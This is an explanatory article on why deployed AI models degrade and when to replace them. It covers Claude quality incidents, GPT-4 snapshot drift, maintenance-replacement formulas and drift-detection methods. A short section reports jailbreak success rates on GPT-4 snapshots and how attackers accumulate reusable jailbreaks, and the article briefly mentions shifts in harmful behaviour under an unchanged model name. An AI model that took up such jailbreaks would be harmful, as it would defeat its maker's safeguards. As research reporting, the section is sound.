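A commercial model reaches its users through servers, caches, filters and a system prompt (standing instructions that the provider places before the user's text). Providers often change these, and a change can suddenly make the model's answers worse even though its weights are the same.

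In August and early September 2025, Claude users reported poor responses. Three faults were responsible. Anthropic's system sent some requests to the wrong servers, produced odd characters or broken code in some outputs, and picked lower-quality responses too often (The Decoder, *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*). In the worst hour, the faults affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic denied degrading the models on purpose. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), it said users' reports had helped it find the bugs.

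Users complained of declining quality again in spring 2026, this time in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which sets how long the model works on a problem, because some users had found the tool so slow that it seemed frozen. On March 26 it introduced a feature meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the feature kept clearing reasoning at every turn, so Claude continued working with less and less memory of why it had made its earlier choices. On April 16 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt asking for shorter messages. A wider set of tests later showed that the line lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%.

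Anthropic's API was unaffected, so Opus 4.6 gave worse results in Claude Code than through the API on the same day, with identical weights.

The ages of the affected models show that faults like these have little to do with age. For the 2025 bugs, the table covers the two that have dates in Anthropic's log, and it measures age from the date in the snapshot's name.

| Change or fault | Dates | Model and age when it began |
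|---|---|---|
| Serving bug | Aug 5 – Sep 4, 2025 | Sonnet 4, just under 3 months |
| Second serving bug | Aug 26 – Sep 5, 2025 | Sonnet 4, 3 months; Haiku 3.5, 10 months; Opus 3, 18 months |
| Lower reasoning effort | Mar 4 – Apr 7, 2026 | Opus 4.6, about a month at most |
| Repeated clearing of reasoning | Mar 26 – Apr 10, 2026 | Opus 4.6, under 2 months |
| Request for shorter messages | Apr 16 – Apr 20, 2026 | Opus 4.7, released that day |

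The prompt change made Opus 4.7 perform worse on its first day in service. None of these faults required retirement either, since Anthropic fixed each within about five weeks and left the models running.

The problems were hard to see from inside Anthropic because, in 2026, its staff were using different builds of Claude Code from the public and its tests were too narrow to pick up a 3% drop (InfoQ, 2026). Stella Laurenzo, a user who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files, found that the tool had shifted from researching a problem first to editing straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her audit, but the symptoms match closely.

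Hosts also compress models to save memory, storing the weights with fewer bits per number. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* reports that a compressed model stayed within 0.8 points of the 8-bit version on every benchmark the company ran. Cloudflare chose those benchmarks, so a customer with an unusual task might see a larger difference. Any loss would happen all at once when the host switched versions.

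### The study that made people think GPT-4 was decaying

A provider can also change a model's weights without changing its name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared OpenAI's March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the share of its programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the prime number task rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

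The study compares two snapshots of GPT-4, each with fixed weights, so it doesn't show either one ageing. Many readers took it as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse, but a customer who stayed on the March snapshot would have seen no decline.

Much of the fall in the programming score came from formatting. The June snapshot put marks around its code that made the code look tidy in a chat window but stopped it from running. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, they found that the share of correct programs had risen from 52% in March to 70% in June.

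The prime-number result is also less reliable than it looks. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the study's first version, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. When the critics tried 500 composites, the March snapshot of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June one almost always answered "composite", so neither was really checking whether the numbers were prime. Chen and colleagues have since added composites to their test, and GPT-4's accuracy still falls to 51%. But they drew those composites at random, so many are even and easy to rule out, while the critics removed every number with a factor below 30. That probably explains why the March snapshot seems to do well in one test and badly in the other.

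The critics accept that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a loss of ability. A program that runs GPT-4's code directly would have broken in June, however good the code was. Such failures appear suddenly when the provider switches versions, and they can affect safety too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. The section on detection discusses undisclosed updates further.

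### What attackers learn

Attackers can keep learning how to break a frozen model, which can't learn from their attacks. Someone who finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer requests its maker trained it to refuse, can post it online for others to reuse. The number of known attacks on the model should therefore grow for as long as it is in service.

The study by Chen and colleagues provides some evidence. They combined the most popular jailbreak from a public collection with 100 sensitive questions. GPT-4's March snapshot answered 78% of them directly, and its June snapshot answered 31%, so replacing the old snapshot eliminated more than half the successes of an attack anyone could copy. GPT-3.5's rate fell only from 100% to 96%, which shows that a newer snapshot can still have nearly all of the old weakness.

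This is weak evidence for an age limit. To show that models become easier to attack with age, researchers would have to test one unchanged snapshot every month against the attacks public at the time, but Chen and colleagues tested one attack on two pairs of snapshots. The failure rate probably rises in steps as people publish new attacks, and faster for a popular model than for an obscure one. A provider can also block a known attack with a filter, without changing the weights. New models have a disadvantage too, because people outside the company have had little time to look for their faults.

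### Falling behind

While investigating the 2026 faults, Anthropic reran its automated code review on the change that had introduced the clearing bug, and gave the models all the code they needed for context. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but its predecessor, Opus 4.6, did not. Opus 4.6 was about two months old and reviewed code as well as it had in February, but a customer still using it in late April was missing bugs that another available model could catch.

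One bug is weak evidence about the two models in general. But the gap in quality between the model in use and the best one available widens only when somebody releases a better model, because the quality of the model in use stays fixed.

In the guideline test by Guan and colleagues, the newer model had no such lead, with GPT-5 scoring 70.7% and GPT-4.1 scoring 71.1%. Newer models may even age faster. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of how language models handle changes in the law, reviews experiments in which newer models were more capable overall but often declined faster on questions about events after their release.

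A model can also fall behind newer ones without exceeding the bank's 5% error limit. If the bank's model makes errors on 4% of payments and a new one would make errors on 2%, the old model is still within the limit. The bank would need a second rule that compares the savings from switching with the cost, using the sum from Regol and colleagues. It makes sense to apply that rule when a new model comes out, whatever the age of the old one.

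### How well age predicts condition

| Cause of decline | What happens to the failure rate | How well calendar age predicts condition |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated knowledge in a language model | Rises steadily for tasks that need recent facts | Fairly well, counted from the training cutoff |
| Drift in a predictive model | Rises in many cases, but can jump, stay flat or follow the seasons | Well enough for groups of similar models, poorly for a single one |
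| Faults and changes in the surrounding software | Jumps, at any age | Hardly at all |
| Attackers' knowledge | Probably rises in steps | Weakly, on little evidence |
| Better successors | Stays flat, while the gap jumps with each release | Only as well as age tracks the pace of releases |

A model's knowledge starts to go out of date at its training cutoff, but providers count the model's age from its release. GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025 with training data that ended in September 2024, so its knowledge was already 14 months old on its first day. Two models released in the same week can have cutoffs a year apart. An organisation that wants an age limit for a model that handles medical or legal facts would do better to count from the cutoff and to set the limit by how fast its field changes.

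The time since the last change predicts software faults better than the model's age does, and the risk is highest soon after a change. Replacing a model is a large change, often with new prompts and settings, so more frequent retirements expose users to more of these early faults.

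## When does it pay to replace something on a schedule?

Replacing a working model early wastes months of good service, but waiting too long risks a failure, which usually costs more than a planned switch. Barlow and Hunter worked out this tradeoff for machines in *Optimum Preventive Maintenance Policies* (1960) by finding the policy that keeps a machine running for the largest share of the time. They also showed that the same equations give the cheapest policy when downtime is replaced with costs. Barlow and Frank Proschan covered the cost version in their 1965 textbook, *Mathematical Theory of Reliability*.

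### The age-replacement rule

Suppose the bank replaces its fraud model at age T, or when the model fails if that happens first. Failure here means that the error rate crosses the 5% limit. A cycle is the time from one replacement to the next. The rule needs four quantities:

- F(T) is the chance that a model fails before age T.
- R(T) = 1 − F(T) is the chance that it is still working at age T.
- Cp is the cost of a planned replacement.
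- Cf is the cost of a failure, including the replacement that follows.

A cycle ends in a planned replacement with probability R(T) and in a failure with probability F(T), so its average cost is Cp·R(T) + Cf·F(T). Its average length is the integral of R(t) from 0 to T, because each short slice of time at age t adds to the model's service only if the model is still working then, which has probability R(t).

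Over many cycles, total cost divided by total time settles at the average cost of a cycle divided by its average length. The long-run cost per month is therefore

C(T) = [Cp·R(T) + Cf·F(T)] / ∫₀ᵀ R(t) dt

and the best replacement age is the T that makes C(T) smallest.

There is a more intuitive way to find that age. If the bank keeps a working model for one more day, it runs the risk of paying Cf instead of Cp. In return, it puts off all its later replacements by a day, which saves a day's worth of average cost. It should keep the model until the two are equal, which happens when

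(Cf − Cp)·h(T) = C(T)

where h(T) is the failure rate at age T.

### An example with a rising failure rate

Suppose a planned replacement costs the bank 1 unit and a failure costs 5. Model lifetimes follow a Weibull distribution, which engineers like because it needs only two numbers, a shape and a scale. The failure rate rises with age if the shape is more than 1, stays constant if it is 1 and falls if it is less. The scale is the age by which 63% of models have failed. With a shape of 2 and a scale of 24 months, the probability that a model survives to age T is R(T) = exp(−(T/24)²), and the failure rate rises linearly from about 2% a month at six months to 8% a month at two years. The costs, shape and scale are invented.

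| Replacement age (months) | Chance of failing first, rising rate | Cost per month, rising rate | Cost per month, constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 0.356 | 0.521 |
| 6 | 6% | 0.211 | 0.355 |
| 9 | 13% | 0.177 | 0.300 |
| 12.3 | 23% | 0.170 | 0.271 |
| 18 | 43% | 0.180 | 0.246 |
| 24 | 63% | 0.197 | 0.233 |
| No planned replacement | 100% | 0.235 | 0.208 |

If the failure rate rises with age, the best age to replace a model is about 12.3 months. Replacing at that age costs 0.170 units a month, compared with 0.235 for waiting until failure. If a unit is $20,000, the bank saves about $1,300 a month. Nearly a quarter of its models will still fail before their planned replacement date.

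Replacing a model at any age from 9 to 18 months costs at most 6% more than replacing it at the best age, so a rough estimate of that age is enough. But a schedule that is far too short, such as three months, costs much more than having no schedule at all.

The bank's January rule differs slightly from this one because it follows the calendar, replacing even a model installed in December after a failure. Engineers call this block replacement. In the example, replacing every 12 months on fixed dates costs about 0.180 a month. Scarf, Alotaibi and colleagues (2024), in *Modified age-based replacement*, study a compromise that keeps the fixed dates but replaces only items past a set age. They found it reasonably efficient as long as the dates are not too far apart. Industry tends to prefer fixed dates because they make staffing and budgets predictable.

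### When the failure rate is constant

Now set the shape to 1, as with the botched software updates in the previous section, and keep everything else the same. R(T) becomes exp(−T/24), its integral is 24·F(T), and the cost per month splits into two parts:

C(T) = Cf/24 + Cp·R(T) / (24·F(T))

The left-hand part, 0.208 a month, is the cost of failures. It does not contain T, so no schedule can reduce it. The other part is the cost of planned replacements, which is always positive and shrinks towards zero as T grows. The cheapest policy is therefore never to replace a working model. Replacing models every 12.3 months, which was the best choice when the failure rate was rising, now adds 30% to the bank's costs.

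ReliaWiki's *Preventive Maintenance* gives the example of a component with a constant failure rate that lasts 100 hours on average and whose owner replaces it every 50 hours. The new component has a 90.48% chance of surviving the next ten hours, the same chance that a working 50-hour-old component would have had.

Planned replacement therefore pays only if the failure rate rises with age and a failure costs more (Cf) than a planned replacement (Cp). These two conditions are not quite sufficient, although ReliaWiki treats them as if they were. Coolen-Schrijner and Coolen show in *On optimality criteria for age replacement* that the failure rate must also, at some age, exceed Cf/(Cf − Cp) divided by the average lifetime.

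With costs of 5 and 1, the required rate is 1.25 times the reciprocal of the average lifetime, which is easy to reach. If a failure costs only 1.2 units, the required rate is six times the reciprocal. The rising rate in the example eventually reaches that level, but the best replacement age is then 81 months, when only about one model in 100,000 would still be running. An organisation with a tested fallback model may be close to this case, because it can switch on the day of a failure at little extra cost, so it may have little reason to replace models on a schedule.

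### How often equipment wears out

*Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), a report sponsored by the US Department of Defense, used airline data to overturn a long-held belief among maintenance engineers. They had thought that most equipment wears out, so more frequent overhauls would prevent more failures. Nowlan and Heap sorted aircraft items into six patterns by how the failure rate changed with age. WBDG, a US reference site on building design and maintenance, lists United Airlines' figures alongside those from two later studies.

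| How the failure rate changes with age | United Airlines, 1968 | Sweden, 1973 | US Navy, 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High when new, then flat, then rising | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| Flat, then rising | 2% | 1% | 17% |
| Rising steadily, with no clear wear-out age | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Low when new, then rising quickly to a plateau | 7% | 11% | 6% |
| Constant | 14% | 15% | 42% |
| High when new, then falling to a plateau | 68% | 66% | 29% |

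The bottom three rows cover items with no wear-out zone, which made up 89% of the total at United. An age limit could help at most the other 11%. Nowlan and Heap concluded that a policy based only on a maximum age would have "little or no effect on the failure rate", whatever age the airline chose.

The 89% is a share of item types, not of failures or money, so the few items that do wear out could still include the most dangerous ones. Records will also show no wear-out for an item that always leaves service before it wears out. And the Navy had 20% of items in the top two rows, compared with United's 6%. Even so, all three studies found that most items had no wear-out zone, and I expect the same of most complicated equipment.

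WBDG attributes this pattern to complexity. Simple parts that rub, corrode or suffer metal fatigue often have a clear wear-out age. Complex items tend to have some early failures, then a failure rate that stays flat or rises gradually. Even when parts do wear, a replacement schedule may not be useful. When engineers ran thirty identical ball bearings until they failed, the lifetimes varied so much that WBDG rules out effective time-based replacement for them.

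A commercial AI model, together with its servers, filters and system prompt, is closer to the complex items. Its software faults come mostly from recent changes, much as in the table's bottom row. The main exception is outdated knowledge, where the decline is fairly steady, as described in the previous section.

### Inspection and warning time

Nowlan and Heap list only four kinds of scheduled task. Mechanics can inspect an item for signs of a coming failure, rework it before a maximum age, discard it before a maximum age, or look for failures that have gone unnoticed. For an AI model, rework corresponds roughly to retraining and discarding to retirement. In a conference paper from the same year, they add that no preventive task works for many items.

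Inspecting an item for a coming failure makes sense only if people can detect its declining resistance to failure and engineers can define a measurable state that counts as a warning. The warning time, from the first detectable sign of a fault to the failure itself, must also be reasonably consistent and long enough to act in.

Mazzuchi, van Noortwijk and Kallen (2007), in *Maintenance Optimization*, describe the delay-time model, a standard way to calculate how often to inspect. A defect appears at a random moment and leads to failure after some delay. If the delay is always d and the owner inspects at intervals of τ, where τ is longer than d, a share (τ − d)/τ of the defects become failures before the next inspection.

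Suppose a fault in the bank's model can be detected two weeks before it causes serious losses. A check every 30 days would miss 16/30 of such faults, or 53%. A weekly check would catch them all, provided the check never fails. But if the bank has to wait six weeks to learn which payments were fraudulent, and has no other sign of the fault, even an hourly check would come too late. The bank also has to bring in a replacement within those two weeks.

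The two sources differ on whether to consider inspection or age first. WBDG's decision tree begins with how serious the failure would be. If the failure matters, the next question is whether condition monitoring works, and a schedule is an option only if monitoring doesn't. Mazzuchi and colleagues also begin with the costs, but they choose a schedule whenever the lifetimes are known and inspection when they aren't. The order makes little difference for most AI models, since nobody knows their lifetimes.

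When no inspection or schedule is effective, both methods lead to redesign, and WBDG also allows the owner to accept the risk or install a backup. Neither method falls back on an arbitrary age limit, because an age limit does not help with faults unrelated to age. The section on missed faults covers what changes when monitoring catches only some faults.

### A successor with faults of its own

The formula treats each replacement as a new copy of the same thing, like a new pump of the same make. An AI model's successor is usually a different design, and its failure rate may start high and then fall. Denardo and Fox (1966) proved in *Nonoptimality of Planned Replacement in Intervals of Decreasing Failure Rate* that the best age for planned replacement is never one at which the failure rate is decreasing. An owner should therefore not schedule a model's retirement for a time when its early faults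 are still becoming less frequent.

Early faults also make every replacement more expensive on average. Suppose one new model in ten has a serious fault at launch that costs the bank 5 units but doesn't require another replacement. This adds 0.5 units to the average cost of each cycle. The best replacement age in the rising-rate example then rises from 12.3 to 15.2 months, and the saving over waiting for failure falls from 28% to 19%. WBDG reports that scheduled overhauls of complex equipment often raise the overall failure rate because they introduce early failures into a previously stable system.

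If the next model will be different, it is also odd to choose a replacement age as though the bank were going to repeat the same cycle forever. Coolen-Schrijner and Coolen discuss an alternative that considers one cycle only. It takes the cost of that cycle divided by its length, and picks the age that makes the average of this ratio smallest. For a Weibull distribution the best age is then

T = scale × [Cp / (shape × (Cf − Cp))]^(1/shape)

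which gives about 8.5 months for the bank, well before 12.3. The difference arises because a failure in the first month counts as 5 units per month, so the one-cycle rule weighs very early failures heavily. It isn't obvious that the bank should care about them that much. Fortunately the choice has small consequences here, since replacing at 8.5 months raises the long-run cost by only about 6%.

### Copies that fail together

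Copies of an AI model share the same weights, so a fault in the weights is present in all of them from the start, and a new jailbreak that works on one copy will probably work on the rest. A failure therefore affects the whole service, whereas when one of an airline's pumps fails, the others usually keep working.

When the failure rate rises with age, a higher cost of failure justifies replacing a model earlier. In the example, raising that cost from 5 units to 50 lowers the best replacement age from 12.3 months to 3.4. When the failure rate is constant, the best policy is still to leave a working model alone, however much a failure costs. People who argue for an age limit because a failure would be catastrophic therefore also need to show that older models are more likely to cause one.

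Shared weights help with monitoring because when one customer finds a fault, the provider can warn the others before they run into it.

The cost of failure is hard to estimate even for ordinary machines. Scarf and colleagues point to the "implied cost of failure", which lets an owner check a policy by calculating what failure would have to cost for that policy to be the best choice. In the rising-rate example, an 18-month limit like Microsoft's would be best if a failure cost about 2.9 times as much as a planned replacement, and a 12-month limit if it cost about 5.2 times as much. A hospital and a hobbyist who rent the same model will have very different ratios, so a single date can't be right for both.

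### Too few lifetimes

The formula also needs a lifetime curve, and the answer depends heavily on the curve's shape. Coolen-Schrijner and Coolen calculated the best replacement ages when a failure costs ten times as much as a planned replacement. With a scale of 24 months, their figures give about 16.5 months for a shape of 1.2, about 8 months for a shape of 2, and about 15.5 months for a shape of 10. Because the best age falls and then rises across these shapes, an owner who doesn't know the shape can't tell whether a guess is too early or too late.

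Doing better may not take much data. Coolen-Schrijner and Coolen used simulated lifetimes of equipment that wears out to test a method that assumes almost nothing about the curve. With only ten observed failures, it usually gave an age close to the best one. It went wrong when the ten lifetimes happened to show no sign of wear.

The census of 22 retired models from the section on company practice would seem large enough on that basis if it recorded when the models failed, but it records only when companies retired them. If a provider retired a sound model at 16 months, we know only that the model would have lasted at least that long. Statisticians call such a lifetime censored, and Scarf and colleagues list heavy censoring among the usual problems with maintenance records. The census could well contain almost no observed failures.

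*Adaptive Age Replacement* (Fox, 1966) examines when an owner should replace something while still learning how long such things last. In its model, the failure rate rises with age under every lifetime distribution the owner considers possible, and an owner who knew the true distribution would do best to replace the item at some finite age. But when the owner is unsure which distribution is true, a rule based on current beliefs can recommend no planned replacement at all.

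Fox suggests that this happens because the average failure rate of a mixed group need not rise, even when the rate for each type in the group does. As a simpler example, suppose half of a provider's models have a hidden flaw that gives them a 10% chance of failing each month, while the others have a 1% chance. The average failure rate starts at 5.5% a month. After a year, most of the flawed models have failed, and the rate among the survivors is about 3.2%. No model has improved, but a long record of good service is evidence that a model doesn't have the flaw.

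A provider that retires a sound model on schedule at 12 months also loses the chance to learn how the model would have done at 18. Fox thought it intuitively right to set replacement ages somewhat too high while learning, but gave no precise rule for how much. A provider might learn more cheaply by keeping a retired model running on a small set of test questions, with no customers depending on it.

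Engineers have doubts about how far to trust the formula. Mazzuchi and colleagues count age replacement among the most applied maintenance models. Scarf and colleagues, however, find little evidence that anyone uses it in practice, although manufacturers' instructions often specify it.

### When a better model comes out

A separate branch of replacement theory doesn't assume that the new machine is identical to the old one. *Equipment Replacement Analysis* (Hartman and Tan, 2014) says equipment is usually replaced because it costs more to run as it ages or because the market offers something better. The second reason can apply even to a machine that works perfectly. *Equipment economics*, a set of Indian engineering course notes from NPTEL, calls this second reason obsolescence. It calls the machine in use the defender and its possible replacement the challenger.

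The basic rule is to keep the defender until the cost of running it a little longer reaches the challenger's lowest average cost over its life. Construction Equipment's *Three steps to a machine replacement decision* states this rule in much the same words for owners of diggers and trucks. The rule is the intuitive version of the earlier age-replacement rule, (Cf − Cp)·h(T) = C(T), with the challenger's average cost on the right-hand side instead of the defender's.

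In the rising-rate example, an identical successor costs 0.170 a month, and the bank switches when the current model is 12.3 months old. If a better successor would cost 0.12 a month, the bank should switch when the current model is 8.6 months old, or immediately if it is already older.

The constant-rate case changes more. Keeping the old model costs (5 − 1)/24, or 0.167 units a month, at any age. An identical successor costs 0.208, so the bank keeps the old model. But a successor that lasts 36 months on average costs 5/36, or 0.139, and the bank should switch on the day it becomes available. The same is true of any successor with an average life above 30 months.

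The comparison should also include the cost of everyday errors. In the first section's retraining example, the new model cut the bank's error costs by $4,000 a month. That adds 0.2 units to the monthly cost of keeping the old model, raising it to 0.367, so the bank should switch even to a successor that lasts no longer and costs 0.208 units a month.

Frequent releases complicate this, because the switch takes five months to pay for itself. If the bank expects to move to an even better model in three months, it would recover only $12,000 of the $20,000 and should skip a generation. In many models of equipment replacement, technology improves smoothly. *Equipment replacement under continuous and discontinuous technological change* (2005) instead includes periodic breakthroughs that each bring a new generation of possible replacements, which is closer to how AI models arrive. When Google replaced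 Gemini 3.7 Flash after eight weeks, its customers could not choose to skip a generation.

The challenger rule works well when the successor has a different design, because the bank can enter the new model's own error rate and early faults. It also gives a sensible answer when the old model isn't ageing. But the bank still lacks data on how long models last, and it has even less of a record for the new model than for the old one. The rule also gives no warning of a sudden fault in the model the bank is using now.

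Providers face a similar comparison. Hartman and Tan note that a new machine may hold its resale value better than the current one, which makes it more attractive. An AI model has no resale value once retired, but each month a provider keeps an old model running, it gives up what the hardware could have earned by serving a newer one. That cost rises with demand for the newer model rather than with the old one's age.

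## How is degradation in a deployed model detected?

Detecting a decline in a model requires something to compare its answers with, so it is harder when outcomes are learned late or never. A weather service learns the next day whether its forecast was right. A bank may wait six weeks to learn that a payment was fraudulent, and a person who asks a chatbot for advice may never find out whether it was good.

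### When the right answers arrive quickly

The simplest monitor compares the model's error rate over a window of its latest predictions with a fixed limit, such as the bank's 5%. If the model's true error rate is 3%, a window of 200 payments will contain six errors on average, but about one window in 25 will contain more than ten by chance and set off a false alarm. A window of 2,000 payments almost never sets off a false alarm, and a bank that checks 100,000 payments a month fills one in less than a day.

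The limit can easily be set too close to the model's normal error rate. Dasari chose a limit of 27% for a simulated data stream on which the model was wrong 23.8% of the time before any drift. With a window of 200 predictions, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about three points, so a model that had not degraded would exceed the limit in roughly one window in seven. With identical settings, the trigger fired only before the drift on two versions of the data, and only after it on a third.

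ADWIN (short for adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007, needs no fixed limit. It compares the model's recent errors with its older ones:

1. Add the newest result to the window, as 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right.
2. Split the window into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁, and take the average of each. Repeat for every possible split.
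3. If the two averages differ by more than a bound at any split, signal a change and drop the older results.
4. Otherwise keep everything and let the window grow.

In its plain form, which Khan and Sadaoui give in their review of drift detectors, the bound is

ε = √[(1/2m) · ln(4n/δ)], where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n is the number of results in the whole window, and δ sets the risk of a false alarm the owner accepts. The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to differ from its true value by chance. The n inside the logarithm widens the bound to allow for testing many splits.

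Dasari used a window of 500 and a δ of 0.002. With an even split, 1/m is 1/250 + 1/250, or 0.008, so 1/(2m) is 0.004. The natural logarithm of 4 × 500/0.002, which is a million, is about 13.8. The product of the two is 0.055, and its square root is 0.235. The error rate must therefore move by about 23.5 percentage points before ADWIN signals a change. The table repeats the calculation for other windows with the same δ.

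| Older results | Newer results | Smallest change that sets off the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 450 | 50 | 39.2 points |
| 250 | 250 | 23.5 points |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 5.8 points |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 2.0 points |

The top row shows that even a sudden fault takes time to detect, because the newer part is small when the fault begins. The bottom row is a month of the bank's payments, just enough to tell an error rate of 3% from one of 5%.

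Most software uses a tighter bound that accounts for how much the errors vary. With 500 results split evenly, a model's error rate would still have to rise about 16 points from 3% before the software flagged it. Lowering δ to avoid false alarms widens the bound again. Dasari found that ADWIN sometimes missed an abrupt drift entirely when δ was 0.001.

Gradual drift is harder to catch in a short window, because the window's older and newer parts barely differ. In the earlier example, a bank model's error rate starts at 3% and rises by 0.1 percentage points each month. A window of 500 payments, which covers a few hours, would never show the change. If the bank lets the window grow, the plain bound gives an alarm after about 12 months, when the error rate is 4.2% and still below the 5% limit. ADWIN can therefore work well for slow drift, but only with a lot of data and a long window.

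The choice of detector may matter less than the amount of data. Khan and Sadaoui scored simple models that they retrained whenever a detector signalled drift. With a decision tree, all six window-based detectors, including ADWIN, led to the same overall score. One of the detectors did badly on real network traffic when paired with a different model, so a detector is still worth testing on one's own data first.

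### When the answers come late

*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) describes how Amazon's monitoring service handles labels that arrive late. The customer attaches an identifier to each request and uploads the correct answer under the same identifier when it becomes available. Every hour the service matches the model's predictions with these answers, computes the error rate and can alert an operator, but frequent checks don't shorten the wait for labels.

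The bank's labels are also incomplete. The bank learns about missed fraud when customers report it, but when the model blocks a payment, the bank may never learn whether the payment was legitimate. The bank can pick payments at random, including blocked ones, and ask the customers about them. With 1,000 answers, it can estimate a 3% error rate to within about one percentage point. This takes staff time every week, but it shortens the wait for labels from weeks to days and covers both missed fraud and wrongly blocked payments.

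### Watching the inputs

If there are no labels, the bank can check whether the payments have changed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two samples of one input, such as payment size. For every amount, it calculates the share of payments below that amount in each sample. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 60% of last year's payments were under $50, compared with 45% of this month's, and no other amount gives a wider gap, the statistic is 0.15.

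The test gives the probability of a gap that large if nothing had changed. In large samples, even a tiny gap is very unlikely to arise by chance. With as many transactions as Dasari's card data, a gap of about half a percentage point counts as a significant shift by Dasari's standard (p < 0.001). This helps explain why so many inputs shifted without a consistent loss of accuracy.

Lenders often use the population stability index (PSI) instead, which measures how big a shift is. They sort the values into bins and compute

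PSI = Σ (new share − old share) · ln(new share / old share)

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 is stable and one above 0.25 is a major shift. With two bins, under and over $50, the bank's PSI is 0.043 + 0.048, or about 0.09. That makes the change minor, although the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would almost certainly flag it. PSI does not rise just because the bank has more data, so a limit on PSI suits a busy bank better.

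Neither measure shows whether the model's answers have got worse. For example, a model that is wrong on 1% of payments under $50 and 6% of larger ones has an error rate of 3% when 60% of payments are small. The error rate rises to 3.75% if the share of small payments falls to 45%, and falls to 2.25% if that share rises to 75%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap is 0.15 in both cases. If thieves learn to imitate ordinary purchases, the model could also miss more and more fraud while its inputs look the same.

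*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) says that practitioners rely on input checks even though these correlate only weakly with real losses in performance. The checks are better at finding broken data. Nigenda and colleagues give the example of a system that switches a measurement from feet to inches, which would immediately ruin a model's predictions and show up in the inputs. Checks for missing or late values might also have given early warning in the hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed, where such gaps accompanied the decline. In these cases the owner should repair the data and keep the model.

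### Estimating errors without labels

Other methods try to estimate the error rate itself. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) groups them by whether they use statistics of the inputs, agreement between several models, or the model's own confidence.

The simplest signal of degradation is the model's average confidence. If a well-calibrated model's average confidence falls from 97% to 94%, its error rate has probably doubled. But calibration often fails first, as it did in the clinical models, so this estimate is least reliable for the models that most need checking.

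Agreement between models can help detect degradation because if two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. When several models that agreed on last year's data start to disagree on this year's, their errors have probably increased. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses this idea to avoid the false alarms that ordinary shift detectors raise when a shift is harmless. It proves that its method can detect harmful shifts from a limited amount of data, under certain assumptions about how the data change. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because if the right answers change and the inputs don't, the models can keep agreeing on answers that are now wrong.

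The 2025 method for incremental monitoring handles gradual change by linking each new batch of unlabelled data to the previous one, in a chain that starts with the original labelled data. Because errors can build up along the chain, the method also uses human labels for selected cases. Labelling some cases seems right in general, since even a few hundred labels can show that an estimate is wrong.

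### Repeated tests for language models

A language model's answers are often too varied for a single error rate, so its users write their own tests and run them repeatedly. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose grouping the tests by what could go wrong and setting a separate limit for each group. For a programming assistant, they suggest that more than 95% of its database code should pass, all of its structured output should have the right format, and none of its code should break the security rules. With a single overall score, gains in one group could hide a failure in another.

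Chishti and colleagues tried this with 25 prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day, then failed a security-related test the next. They suspect an unannounced change in the infrastructure, but the failure may have been chance, because they also saw answers to identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another. They admit they chose their limits by intuition.

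Small test sets often miss degradation. A model that breaks a rule once in 50 requests has a 60% chance of passing 25 independent tests. Anthropic's narrower tests missed a loss of about three points in Claude Code. An 80% chance of detecting a three-point fall from a pass rate of 80% requires roughly 2,800 questions per run, or fewer if each run uses the same questions.

It takes less work to check what kind of response the system gives. *RADE* (2026) measures the share of test requests for which two versions choose different outcomes, such as answering, refusing, or passing the case to a person. A change in this share shows which requests need a closer look, but it would miss a model that still answers every question and now gets more of them wrong, so *RADE* also scores responses for correctness. It calls for fresh test questions alongside the fixed ones, because a model with outdated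 medical knowledge would keep passing a test whose answer key is just as old.

Many companies use a second language model as a judge to score the answers, but the judge can change too. *MOSS* (2026), a system for monitoring search and recommendations, records the judge, the average score and the share of alerts for every run, and compares each run with two earlier periods. If scores fall for every product at once, the cause may well be a change in the judge.

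### Is the API still serving the same model?

Customers who pay for a fixed snapshot may want to check that they are still getting it. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected answers to the same prompts from an API and from a trusted copy of the model, then tested whether both sets could have come from the same source. With about ten answers per prompt, the test caught a typical alteration about three times in four (median power 77.4%). In summer 2024 they tested 31 commercial services for four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that didn't match those from Meta's released weights.

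The test does worse on small alterations. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tried it on compressed versions of smaller models, and it detected the compression less than 20% of the time, usually close to 5%. The test was set to raise false alarms 5% of the time, so it usually flagged compressed models about as often as it would flag unchanged ones. *You've Changed* (2025) applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to large samples of generated text, and suggests that developers share the cost of collecting them.

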